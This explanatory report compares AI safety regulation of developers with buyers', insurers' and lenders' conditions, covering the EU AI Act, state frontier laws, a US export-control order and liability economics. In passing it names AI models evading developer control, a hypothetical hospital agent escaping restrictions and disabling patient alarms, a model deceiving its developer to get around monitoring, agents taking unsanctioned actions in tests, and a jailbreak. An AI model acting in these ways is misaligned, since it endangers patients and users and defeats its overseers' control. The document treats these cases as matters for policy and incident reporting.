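# Upstream rules and buyers' conditions in AI safety governance

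## What are upstream and demand-side levers?

AI safety governance consists of the laws, contracts and institutional habits that lead companies to limit the harm their AI systems can do. Most of it applies to the developer, the company that trains a model and offers it to others. Upstream levers are legal duties and liabilities that a regulator or court enforces against the developer. For example, a legislature can order a developer to test a model before release, and a court can make the developer pay for an injury afterwards. Demand-side levers are conditions that buyers, insurers, lenders and investors set for doing business with the developer or its customers. For example, a hospital can decline to buy an untested model, an insurer can decline to cover it, and a bank can decline to lend.

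Both kinds of lever can require the same thing, such as an independent safety test, in which an outside organisation examines a new model for dangerous behaviour before the developer releases it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for such examinations, grades them by how far a reader can rely on the result. The lightest grade takes a few weeks to a few months. The examiners query several versions of the model, switch off its safety filters and read a limited set of internal documents. The heaviest grade is continuous verification, with enough access to catch a company that is trying to deceive its examiners. A law or contract that requires only "an independent test" therefore leaves most of the details open, and whoever decides them holds much of the power.

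### From the chip to the user

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another when it supplies inputs that make the other's AI work possible. Furthest upstream are the companies that design and make chips, such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and those that rent out computing power. A developer uses that computing power to train a model. A cloud host, often the same company that rented out the computing power, then runs the finished model and sells access to it. A product builder puts the model inside an application, a deployer puts the application into use, and the user comes last.

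*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a company that makes a tool to read lung X-rays for signs of cancer. The company buys a voice-recognition model from another company so that doctors can dictate their comments, then sells the whole tool to a hospital. The hospital has no contract with the voice model's supplier. But Brown points out that deployers often need information from further up the chain to meet their own legal duties, and a way to report faults to the supplier who can fix them.

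Upstream levers act directly on the developer. A buyer's conditions, such as a hospital's, have to pass through each contract in the supply chain to reach the developer. Buyers usually do this with a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier to impose the same duty on its own suppliers. Insurers can attach conditions for any company in the chain that buys cover. Lenders and investors can set conditions earliest, because developers need money for chips and training long before a model brings in revenue.

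Real supply chains are more complicated. ByteDance, for example, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service, according to public documents that Cen and colleagues collected. OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. When a developer uses its own model in-house, there is no outside buyer.

The chain is also narrow near the top. Cen and colleagues found that 1,204 companies had ties concerning AI models, but these ties were as concentrated as if about 28 companies had shared them equally. The figure is only a rough guide because they counted published relationships rather than sales and began their search from 36 model providers. Still, it helps explain the appeal of acting on developers, since a few companies' safety work affects a great many products. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that an audit of a downstream company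 is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model it uses. Testing the model can also miss problems that matter downstream. For example, a test showing that a voice model doesn't help hackers doesn't measure whether it mishears drug names, which a hospital would need to know.

### Rules before harm, liability after it

A safety rule bars a developer from releasing a model that has not been tested. Liability allows the release, but the developer must pay damages if the model injures someone and a court holds the developer responsible. A developer that expects to pay damages may choose to have the model tested even if no rule requires it.

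Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, set the two methods side by side. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society does best when the company minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Liability gives the company a different sum to minimise:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

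Here *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the value of the company's assets. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the full harm it might cause. Suppose a model could do $10 billion of damage, its developer has $2 billion in assets, and the chance of a suit is one half because victims may struggle to trace the harm to its source. The developer then expects an accident to cost it $1 billion, a tenth of the damage, so it spends too little on precautions.

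A rule avoids this weakness, since the developer must comply whatever its assets. But Shavell's regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, and so sets one standard to suit the average risk. Companies with safer products then take too much care, and those with more dangerous products take too little. In the model, combining a rule with liability is generally best. The standard can be lower than it would be without liability, because liability leads the riskier companies to exceed it. If companies are very unlikely to pay for harm, though, liability adds nothing, and only the rule makes them take care. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, also considers administrative cost.

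The basic model's assumption that each company knows how much harm it could do fits AI badly. This knowledge is the main advantage of liability, but *Frontier AI Auditing* starts from nearly the opposite premise, that developers have a limited ability to anticipate the risks their systems pose to others. In Shavell's extended model, a company that underestimates its risk takes still less care, and a better-informed regulator can make up the difference. However, a regulator would not obviously be better informed about a new AI model. An independent test is partly an attempt to produce the knowledge that both liability and regulation depend on.

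### Permission to sell and willingness to buy

Market access, the ability to sell in a given market, depends on both legal permission and willing buyers. A developer might comply with the law of every US state and still win no hospital contracts, because the hospitals want a test report that no statute requires. And if a product is prohibited, demand from hospitals does not make it lawful.

Buyers' conditions deserve more attention where no single regulator covers the market. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) advises businesses to plan for 50 different regulatory frameworks. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them not to. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into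 2026* (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July.

Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, complains that companies operating across state lines therefore face differing definitions, duties and enforcement. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies that wants a single national approach, so it has a reason to overstate the problem. Many of the bills also concern chatbots, watermarks or digital replicas of people, and have little to do with testing a model before release. But authority is divided among the states, and among countries too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes mandatory risk categories and certification schemes that differ between jurisdictions. This is called fragmentation, which means that regulators share authority over a market and their rules differ, overlap or leave gaps.

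A purchase contract can apply across state lines. A hospital group with sites in twelve states, for example, can write one test requirement into one contract. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards, suggests that governments build shared standards into public procurement, so that their buying power shapes the market while each jurisdiction keeps its own legal thresholds. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no organisation controls frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, from model to deployment. It looks instead to several partly independent sources of pressure, including public purchasers and the largest asset managers, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds. Both are proposals, and buyers' requirements can vary as much as states' rules. If a hundred hospitals ask for a hundred different tests, the developer still faces a patchwork of requirements.

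### The four market mechanisms

Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the general case for demand-side pressure. They describe four mechanisms:

- Insurance spreads risk. An insurer takes on a company's losses for a premium, and can charge more for dangerous practices, turn an applicant away, or write an exclusion, a term that removes a class of losses from cover.
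- Auditing uncovers information. An outside body examines a company against a standard, and may certify the result.
- Procurement turns a large buyer's requirements into common practice, because suppliers who want the contract build their products to fit.
- Investor due diligence, the scrutiny of a company before putting money into it, steers capital.

Auditing provides assurance, meaning evidence that a system or company meets a stated requirement. Unlike the other levers, auditing has no consequences of its own, because a bad result changes nothing until a buyer, insurer or investor acts on it.

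Moreira Tomei and colleagues claim that these mechanisms could create powerful incentives for safe development if AI companies disclosed information in a standard form. They want the mechanisms to work alongside regulation, and expressly do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society's interests.

Their reasoning begins with uncertainty, which puts customers and investors off. They express the worth of an AI investment as a risk-adjusted value:

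*RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)*

*E(X)* is the expected return, *σ(X)* measures how widely the outcome might vary, and *λ* measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a product is expected to return $10 million, with a *σ* of $6 million, and *λ* is 0.5. The investor values it at $7 million. If a safety test reduces *σ* to $2 million, the value rises to $9 million, so the test is worth paying for if it costs less than $2 million, even if no law requires it.

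This calculation works only if the investor can see the risk. According to the paper, information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about the risk than the buyer or insurer does, can make some investors more cautious, while others, in a period of enthusiasm, become less cautious and invest too much. The paper therefore emphasizes disclosure, which all four mechanisms need.

A harder problem is that *E(X)* counts the investor's own returns and, as Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge, leaves out harm to other people unless someone deliberately adds it. Liability law is one way to add it. Their example of the oil company BP shows how investor pressure can depend on that law, perhaps more than they intend. They credit pressure from investors after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 with improving BP's safety governance. But the law had already made oil spills expensive for shareholders,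 and by their figures the clean-up and legal settlements cost BP $65 billion.

### One safety test, four ways to require it

The same pre-release test can appear in a statute, a purchase contract, an insurance policy or a loan agreement.

| Where the requirement sits | Who sets the standard | Who checks it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, often leaving detail to a regulator or standards body | The regulator, from the tester's report or its own inspection | A fine, or an order to stop or withdraw the release |
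| Purchase contract | The buyer, or both sides in negotiation | The buyer, usually by reading the report | Refused delivery, damages, or loss of the contract |
| Insurance policy | The insurer | The insurer, at application and renewal, and again after a claim | A higher premium, refusal of cover, or an unpaid claim |
| Loan agreement | The lender | The lender, from the borrower's regular certificates | No further funds, a higher interest rate, or early repayment |

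The statute binds every developer it covers, including one that needs no insurance or loan. Illinois has passed a law of this kind, which requires independent audits of certain large frontier developers. The regulator does not have to run the test itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors private auditors under public supervision, arguing that most governments struggle to hire the necessary experts and keep up with the technology.

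The hospital's purchase contract is with the maker of the X-ray tool. The maker promises that any model inside the tool has passed the test, and must get the same promise from the voice-model company. If that company refuses, the hospital can only pursue the tool maker or buy something else. A developer that refuses also loses only the business at stake, and may reasonably prefer losing one hospital's business to paying for months of testing.

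Insurance makes companies pay for liability through premiums before an accident rather than through a judgment after it. It also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, and one way insurers guard against this is to require tests. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a certificate without which insurers would refuse cover, and argues that an uninsurable system would be commercially unusable. That follows only if a statute, a customer's contract or a lender's terms oblige the company to insure. Otherwise, a rich developer may go uninsured because it can bear its own losses, and a developer with too few assets to pay a judgment may do so because it has little to protect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours using insurance to regulate frontier developers, but accepts that it is unlikely to reach its full potential unless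 policymakers design a mandate.

A lender would write the test into a covenant, a promise that lasts for the life of the loan. Skipping the test could then put the developer in default even if it had made every payment and harmed nobody. The lender may hesitate to enforce the covenant, since forcing the developer into bankruptcy would endanger the lender's own money. Developers funded by revenue or shareholders' capital do not sign such covenants.

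One test report could in principle serve regulators, hospitals, lenders and insurers. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects shared audits to save companies and public agencies from having to evaluate models themselves, and to let insurers offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. But their concerns differ. A regulator is concerned with harm the model might do to the public, a hospital with harm to its patients, and a lender with repayment. An insurer whose policy excludes catastrophic losses has little reason to require a test for catastrophic risks, however good the test is.

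### Reach, adaptability and coordination cost

Reach is the share of developers, uses and risks that a lever can affect. To measure the reach of a required test, an observer could list the developers that must take it, add up their share of all model use, and note which hazards it covers. A statute's reach depends on its jurisdiction and thresholds. A purchase contract doesn't cover models that a developer uses only in-house or that anyone may download for free, since nobody signs a contract to buy them.

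Adaptability is how quickly someone can change a lever's requirements when the technology changes. It can be measured as the number of days between the discovery of a new hazard and the date a revised test binds the developer. An insurer can rewrite a one-year policy at renewal, while a legislature may need a whole session to amend a statute. But private terms are not always quicker to change. A five-year loan agreement can stay as it is until both sides agree to alter it, and a regulator with delegated powers might revise its rules sooner.

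Coordination cost is the time and money that separate authorities or buyers need to make compatible demands and check compliance once. One could measure it for a single release by adding the hours and fees they spend agreeing on a common test to the cost of any tests the developer still has to repeat. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200% rise in compliance costs could turn a startup's operating margin from 13% to −7%. Duplicate demands that a large developer would barely notice could therefore drive a small one out of the market.

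## What do regulators and courts require of AI developers, and where are the gaps?

Four statutes now place safety duties directly on developers of the most capable AI models: the European Union's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The European and Californian duties already apply, and those of New York and Illinois begin on 1 January 2027. The four laws mostly require documentation and disclosure. None requires developers to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. The US government came close to imposing such a requirement in June 2026, when it used export controls to take two models off the market.

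### The four statutes

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Article 53 requires developers of these models to keep technical documentation, give product builders the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

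The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postpones the duties for many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. Stand-alone systems now have until December 2027, and those inside regulated products until August 2028. The amendment did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, whose core duties have applied since August 2025, with penalties available from August 2026. Your AI Reference, a legal information site, noted before the amendment's adoption that it left these duties alone. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the amendment gives a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

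The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They must publish a short report on each new model's intended uses and restrictions, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use in-house.

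"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

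Illinois copied most of this wording into its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. Legislators then replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) gives the resulting thresholds as 10^26 operations and $500 million, as in the other two states. The legislative trackers BillTrack50 and PolicyRisk describe New York's penalties.

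| Law and start date | Who must comply | Main duties | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (August 2025) | Developers that place such models on the EU market, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for systemic-risk models | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
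| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Registration, safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney General and a new state oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration |
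| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | Same thresholds as California | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit | Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency | Same as New York |

The penalties differ far more than the duties do. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If the same developer could save $5 million by skipping its Illinois audit, it would still be $4 million better off after paying the largest fine for a first violation. The fine alone would therefore give it little reason to pay for the audit, though it might do so to protect its reputation or satisfy a customer.

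### The developer writes its own standard

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address. They include how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects model weights (the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model). But the law does not set a danger threshold or require any particular test. A developer that rarely uses outside testers can apparently comply by describing that practice.

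A large developer that breaks its own published framework violates the law. It can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This gives the developer a reason to write vaguely, since each specific commitment is another it could breach. But customers and journalists can compare the framework with a competitor's, which is a reason to be specific.

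Illinois's audit is a limited check on this. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and disclosure duties. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe, and the annual audit need not take place before a release. Under fairly strict independence rules, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes. The state and the public then receive a redacted copy of the report.

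The penalty clauses also have an odd gap. California and Illinois require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers. A startup with $100 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold would have to report an incident but would face no fine under those clauses for failing to do so.

The computing threshold could become outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations, because those models would fall outside the state laws. California's legislature anticipated this kind of problem in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. Those changes take effect only if the legislature passes them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education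 (RAISE) Act* contains a section on rulemaking authority, which might let officials update some details faster.

### Europe's reach over foreign sellers

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains. A developer in San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris if it offers its model to European customers. Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU, so that the AI Office has someone there to contact.

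It is less clear whether European law changes the models that people use elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two sides of the debate. The EU's data protection law had worldwide effects because companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then had no economic reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. One side argues that AI compliance is easier to split by market, because a developer can train one model, give European customers full documentation and give everyone else the minimum. The other side points to the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show compliance. Its safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

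Both arguments seem right, but about different duties. A developer can easily publish a summary of its training data only in Europe, but if European testing shows that a model helps people make weapons, retraining the model would protect everyone who uses it. The developer might instead keep the model out of Europe, and then European law would protect nobody elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues also cite a sceptic who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile because the US government values its AI industry.

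Most other countries have little binding AI law. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the more demanding rules for developers, but neither can easily enforce them against companies based abroad.

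### A voluntary framework and an export-control order

In the United States, the federal government has gained influence over model releases without a statute. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. This influence began with an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order told agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or permits.

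Ten days later, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the export-control directive, received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Export controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of them of this kind.

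The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find, though it had a commercial interest in playing the problem down. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a statutory process with clear technical grounds. The models returned on 1 July.

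OpenAI limited its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. No published rule required OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it would have been hard to refuse a government with that power.

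The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes the administration, but its complaint about secrecy is easy to check. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, and in October Conner still could not establish which models it covered. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, calls the system arbitrary because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) makes the broader legal criticism that the June order relies on executive discretion and seeks to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

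The June directive, which took effect worldwide within hours, was a stronger demonstration of force than any of the state laws. But it was nearly useless to other developers as a safety rule, because they could not learn from it what test their own models had to pass.

### Federal pressure on state laws

While the administration was taking control of some releases, it was also trying to stop states from regulating AI. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) describes an order of 11 December 2025 that directed the Attorney General to sue states over AI laws considered unconstitutional. The order also revived a proposal, which Congress had declined to enact, to withhold federal money from states with unwelcome AI laws. It mainly targeted money left over in a federal broadband programme. The law firm DWT (2025) predicted that states would challenge any concrete step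 to carry out the order.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Overriding one generally requires an act of Congress that pre-empts it or a court ruling that it is unconstitutional. The December order therefore instructed White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform national framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). By early June 2026, according to Pillsbury, members of both parties had circulated a draft that would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which does not concern catastrophic risk.

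Illinois enacted the strictest of the three frontier laws seven months after the order, despite the threat to funding. The threat may have deterred other states, but that is harder to observe. SB 53 already yields wherever federal law pre-empts it or wherever it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A federal purchase contract could therefore override part of a state safety law.

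Lawyers disagree about how much state laws have fragmented the market. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to be a national standard in practice, because developers will operate in those states and everywhere else. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. California and Illinois define catastrophic risk in almost identical words, which supports DWT's view. The patchwork appears in administrative rules, such as how long a registration lasts, which is two years in New York and one in Illinois.

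### One incident, four reports

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's model runs as a software agent in a hospital group's network. The model escapes its restrictions and shuts off patient alarms in Los Angeles, Chicago and Brussels, and a patient dies in each city. The developer learns all this at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027. It has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires signatories to report a death within ten days.

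| Jurisdiction | What triggers the report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | 9 am on Thursday 4 March, 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| EU | A serious incident, which includes a death or serious harm to health | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 11 March under the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
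| California | Same as Illinois | 16 March, 15 days after discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

If the model still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois would also require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York would expect a fourth report, also within 72 hours. Four reports are a small burden for a company of this size. The greater problem is that each agency may open its own inquiry, asking its own questions and holding a different part of the evidence.

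If an AI agent destroyed $100 million of equipment but hurt nobody, that may well be a serious incident in the EU, where serious harm to property counts. In California and Illinois, the developer would usually have nothing to report, because the loss is below $1 billion and nobody was injured. It would still have to report if the model had deceived it to get around monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

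Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and others, which found that neither law requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. Ten chemical attacks that each injured ten people would harm 100 people, but none would pass California's 50-person threshold. Near misses have already occurred. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed nineteen cases in which agents took unsanctioned action during its tests. SB 53 would generally require a report of such an event only if somebody was hurt.

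Hospitals and insurers will not see the reports that developers file, because all three states exempt those reports from public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals from January 2027, and Illinois from 2029. The exemptions protect trade secrets and may encourage candour, but buyers learn little from accidents reported to the state. Even other regulators might not learn of them. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

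### What an injured person must prove

Few of the injuries that AI is likely to cause will be catastrophic as the statutes define it. The frontier laws normally won't cover a chatbot that encourages one person to commit suicide, or a voice model that misrecognizes a drug name. Illinois expressly denies individuals the right to sue under its Act. Victims have to use general liability law, which the California and Illinois statutes leave in place.

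In the United States, a person who sues a developer for negligence must usually prove that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused an injury as a result. A product liability claim focuses on a defect in the product or its warnings, but the claimant must still prove that the defect caused the injury. Courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that a mother could pursue product claims over the design of a chatbot app that her son had used before his suicide. The ruling did not decide whether the app had caused his death.

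The X-ray tool from the previous section shows why causation is difficult to prove. Suppose its voice model writes down the wrong drug and a patient is injured. The error might have come from the model, the tool maker's audio software or a noisy room. A doctor should also have checked the note. The developer may have replaced the model since, and it holds most of the test results that would show whether the original was defective.

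Even perfect test results might not help an injured patient prove causation. Suppose a careless update raises the model's error rate on spoken drug names from two in 1,000 to three in 1,000. The update then causes one in three errors. A claimant in a civil case must normally show that the defect more likely than not caused the injury, and a one-in-three chance is not enough. If the errors can't be told apart, every injured patient could lose, although the update caused a third of their injuries. In Shavell's model, that weakens the developer's incentive to take care.

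Europe is about to make such claims easier. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The claimant doesn't have to show that anybody was careless, but must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company may rebut that presumption. Courts will have to decide whether a one-in-three chance could count as "likely".

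If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive lets the injured person claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and lost data. The directive excludes property used only for work, and free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Someone unfairly rejected for a job by an AI system has to rely on other law. The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have helped with such claims by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output.

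State attorneys general can avoid part of the causation problem by using consumer protection laws. Under these laws, a state can often win penalties or a court order by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the deception caused a particular death. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, even though it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. The allegations are unproven, and the cases could take years.

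### How contracts move the loss

Contracts often determine which company bears the cost of what a victim recovers under liability law. AI vendors commonly cap their liability to business customers, for instance at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, so the customer can end up paying for a fault it had no means of finding.

Suppose the hospital in the drug-name case settles with the patient for $3 million. Its contract with the tool maker caps claims at a year's fees, $200,000. The tool maker's contract with the voice model's developer caps claims at $50,000. If each company recovers as much as its contract allows, the hospital loses $2.8 million, the tool maker $150,000 and the developer $50,000. The developer bears less than 2% of the loss, though it could have prevented the error at the lowest cost.

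The cap does not bind the patient, who signed neither contract and can still try to sue the developer. The EU directive also forbids contract terms that limit a company's liability to the injured person, but it does not generally stop businesses from dividing the cost among themselves afterwards. A hospital that wants a higher cap has to negotiate for it, and a small customer buying on standard terms will rarely get one.

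Vendors have a reasonable argument for capping their liability. A developer that sells a model for a few cents per use cannot know whether a customer will use it to write birthday cards or record prescriptions, and unlimited liability would raise the price for both uses. A cap can make sense where the deployer controls the risk, but it makes less sense for a defect that only the developer could have detected, such as a faulty update.

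### The case for acting upstream, and enforcement so far

One reason to act upstream is that there are few developers. Another is that developers can change the model itself, and training determines many of its dangerous capabilities. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children. A model's ability to produce them depends largely on its training data and safety tuning, and the harm can occur wherever the model is available. State law can also cover activities that involve no buyer. SB 53 requires reports on models that a developer uses only in-house, and protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger.

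Legislation is slow to take effect. Illinois's audit duty begins about eighteen months after the governor signed the law, and a developer could release several generations of models in that time. The EU amended its high-risk rules before most of them had applied. Opponents can also use the delay to fight a state law in court or persuade Congress to pre-empt it. But New York adopted California's text, which shows that legislatures can agree on common rules without a national regulator.

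There is little evidence yet on enforcement, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four. New York is still building its capacity. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened registration in November, and the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act the same month (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). These officials will have to judge frameworks written by companies with far more staff and money. Developers' fees will pay for some of the oversight, but the state may still be unable to hire people who know how to test a frontier model.

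## Does it matter whether the duty falls on the developer or on its customers?

A state that wants safer X-ray tools can regulate the company that trains the voice model, the company that builds the tool, or both. The tool maker knows which drug names doctors dictate, while the model developer knows where its model tends to fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this kind of split in knowledge that nobody in the chain has a complete picture of the system.

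Two purely theoretical economic models predict how the companies would respond to each choice, but they differ on whether a duty on customers alone can make products less safe. In both, the customer is a company that builds a product on a developer's AI model, as the tool maker does.

### How a weak rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game with one developer and one or more customers. It runs in this order:

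1. A regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the customer or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the product's revenue.
3. The developer builds a model with safety *g* and pays for that work.
4. The customer adapts the model, raising its safety to *s*, and pays for the increase.
5. The product earns revenue, and the companies split it as agreed.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that matters to buyers, and revenue is *r* times the final safety level. If the developer's share of revenue is *δ*, the profits are:

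*Developer: δrs − c₀g²*

*Customer: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²*

The costs *c₀g²* and *c₁(s − g)²* grow with the square of the effort, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Suppose *r* is 2, the companies split revenue equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then earns an amount equal to the final safety level, minus the cost of its own work. (Fixing the share keeps the arithmetic short. In the paper, the parties bargain over it.)

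The customer moves last and adds 0.5 to the safety level of whatever model it receives, because adding more would cost more than it earns. The developer can predict this, so it expects to earn *g + 0.5 − g²*, which is greatest when *g* is 0.5. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 1.0, and each company earns 0.75.

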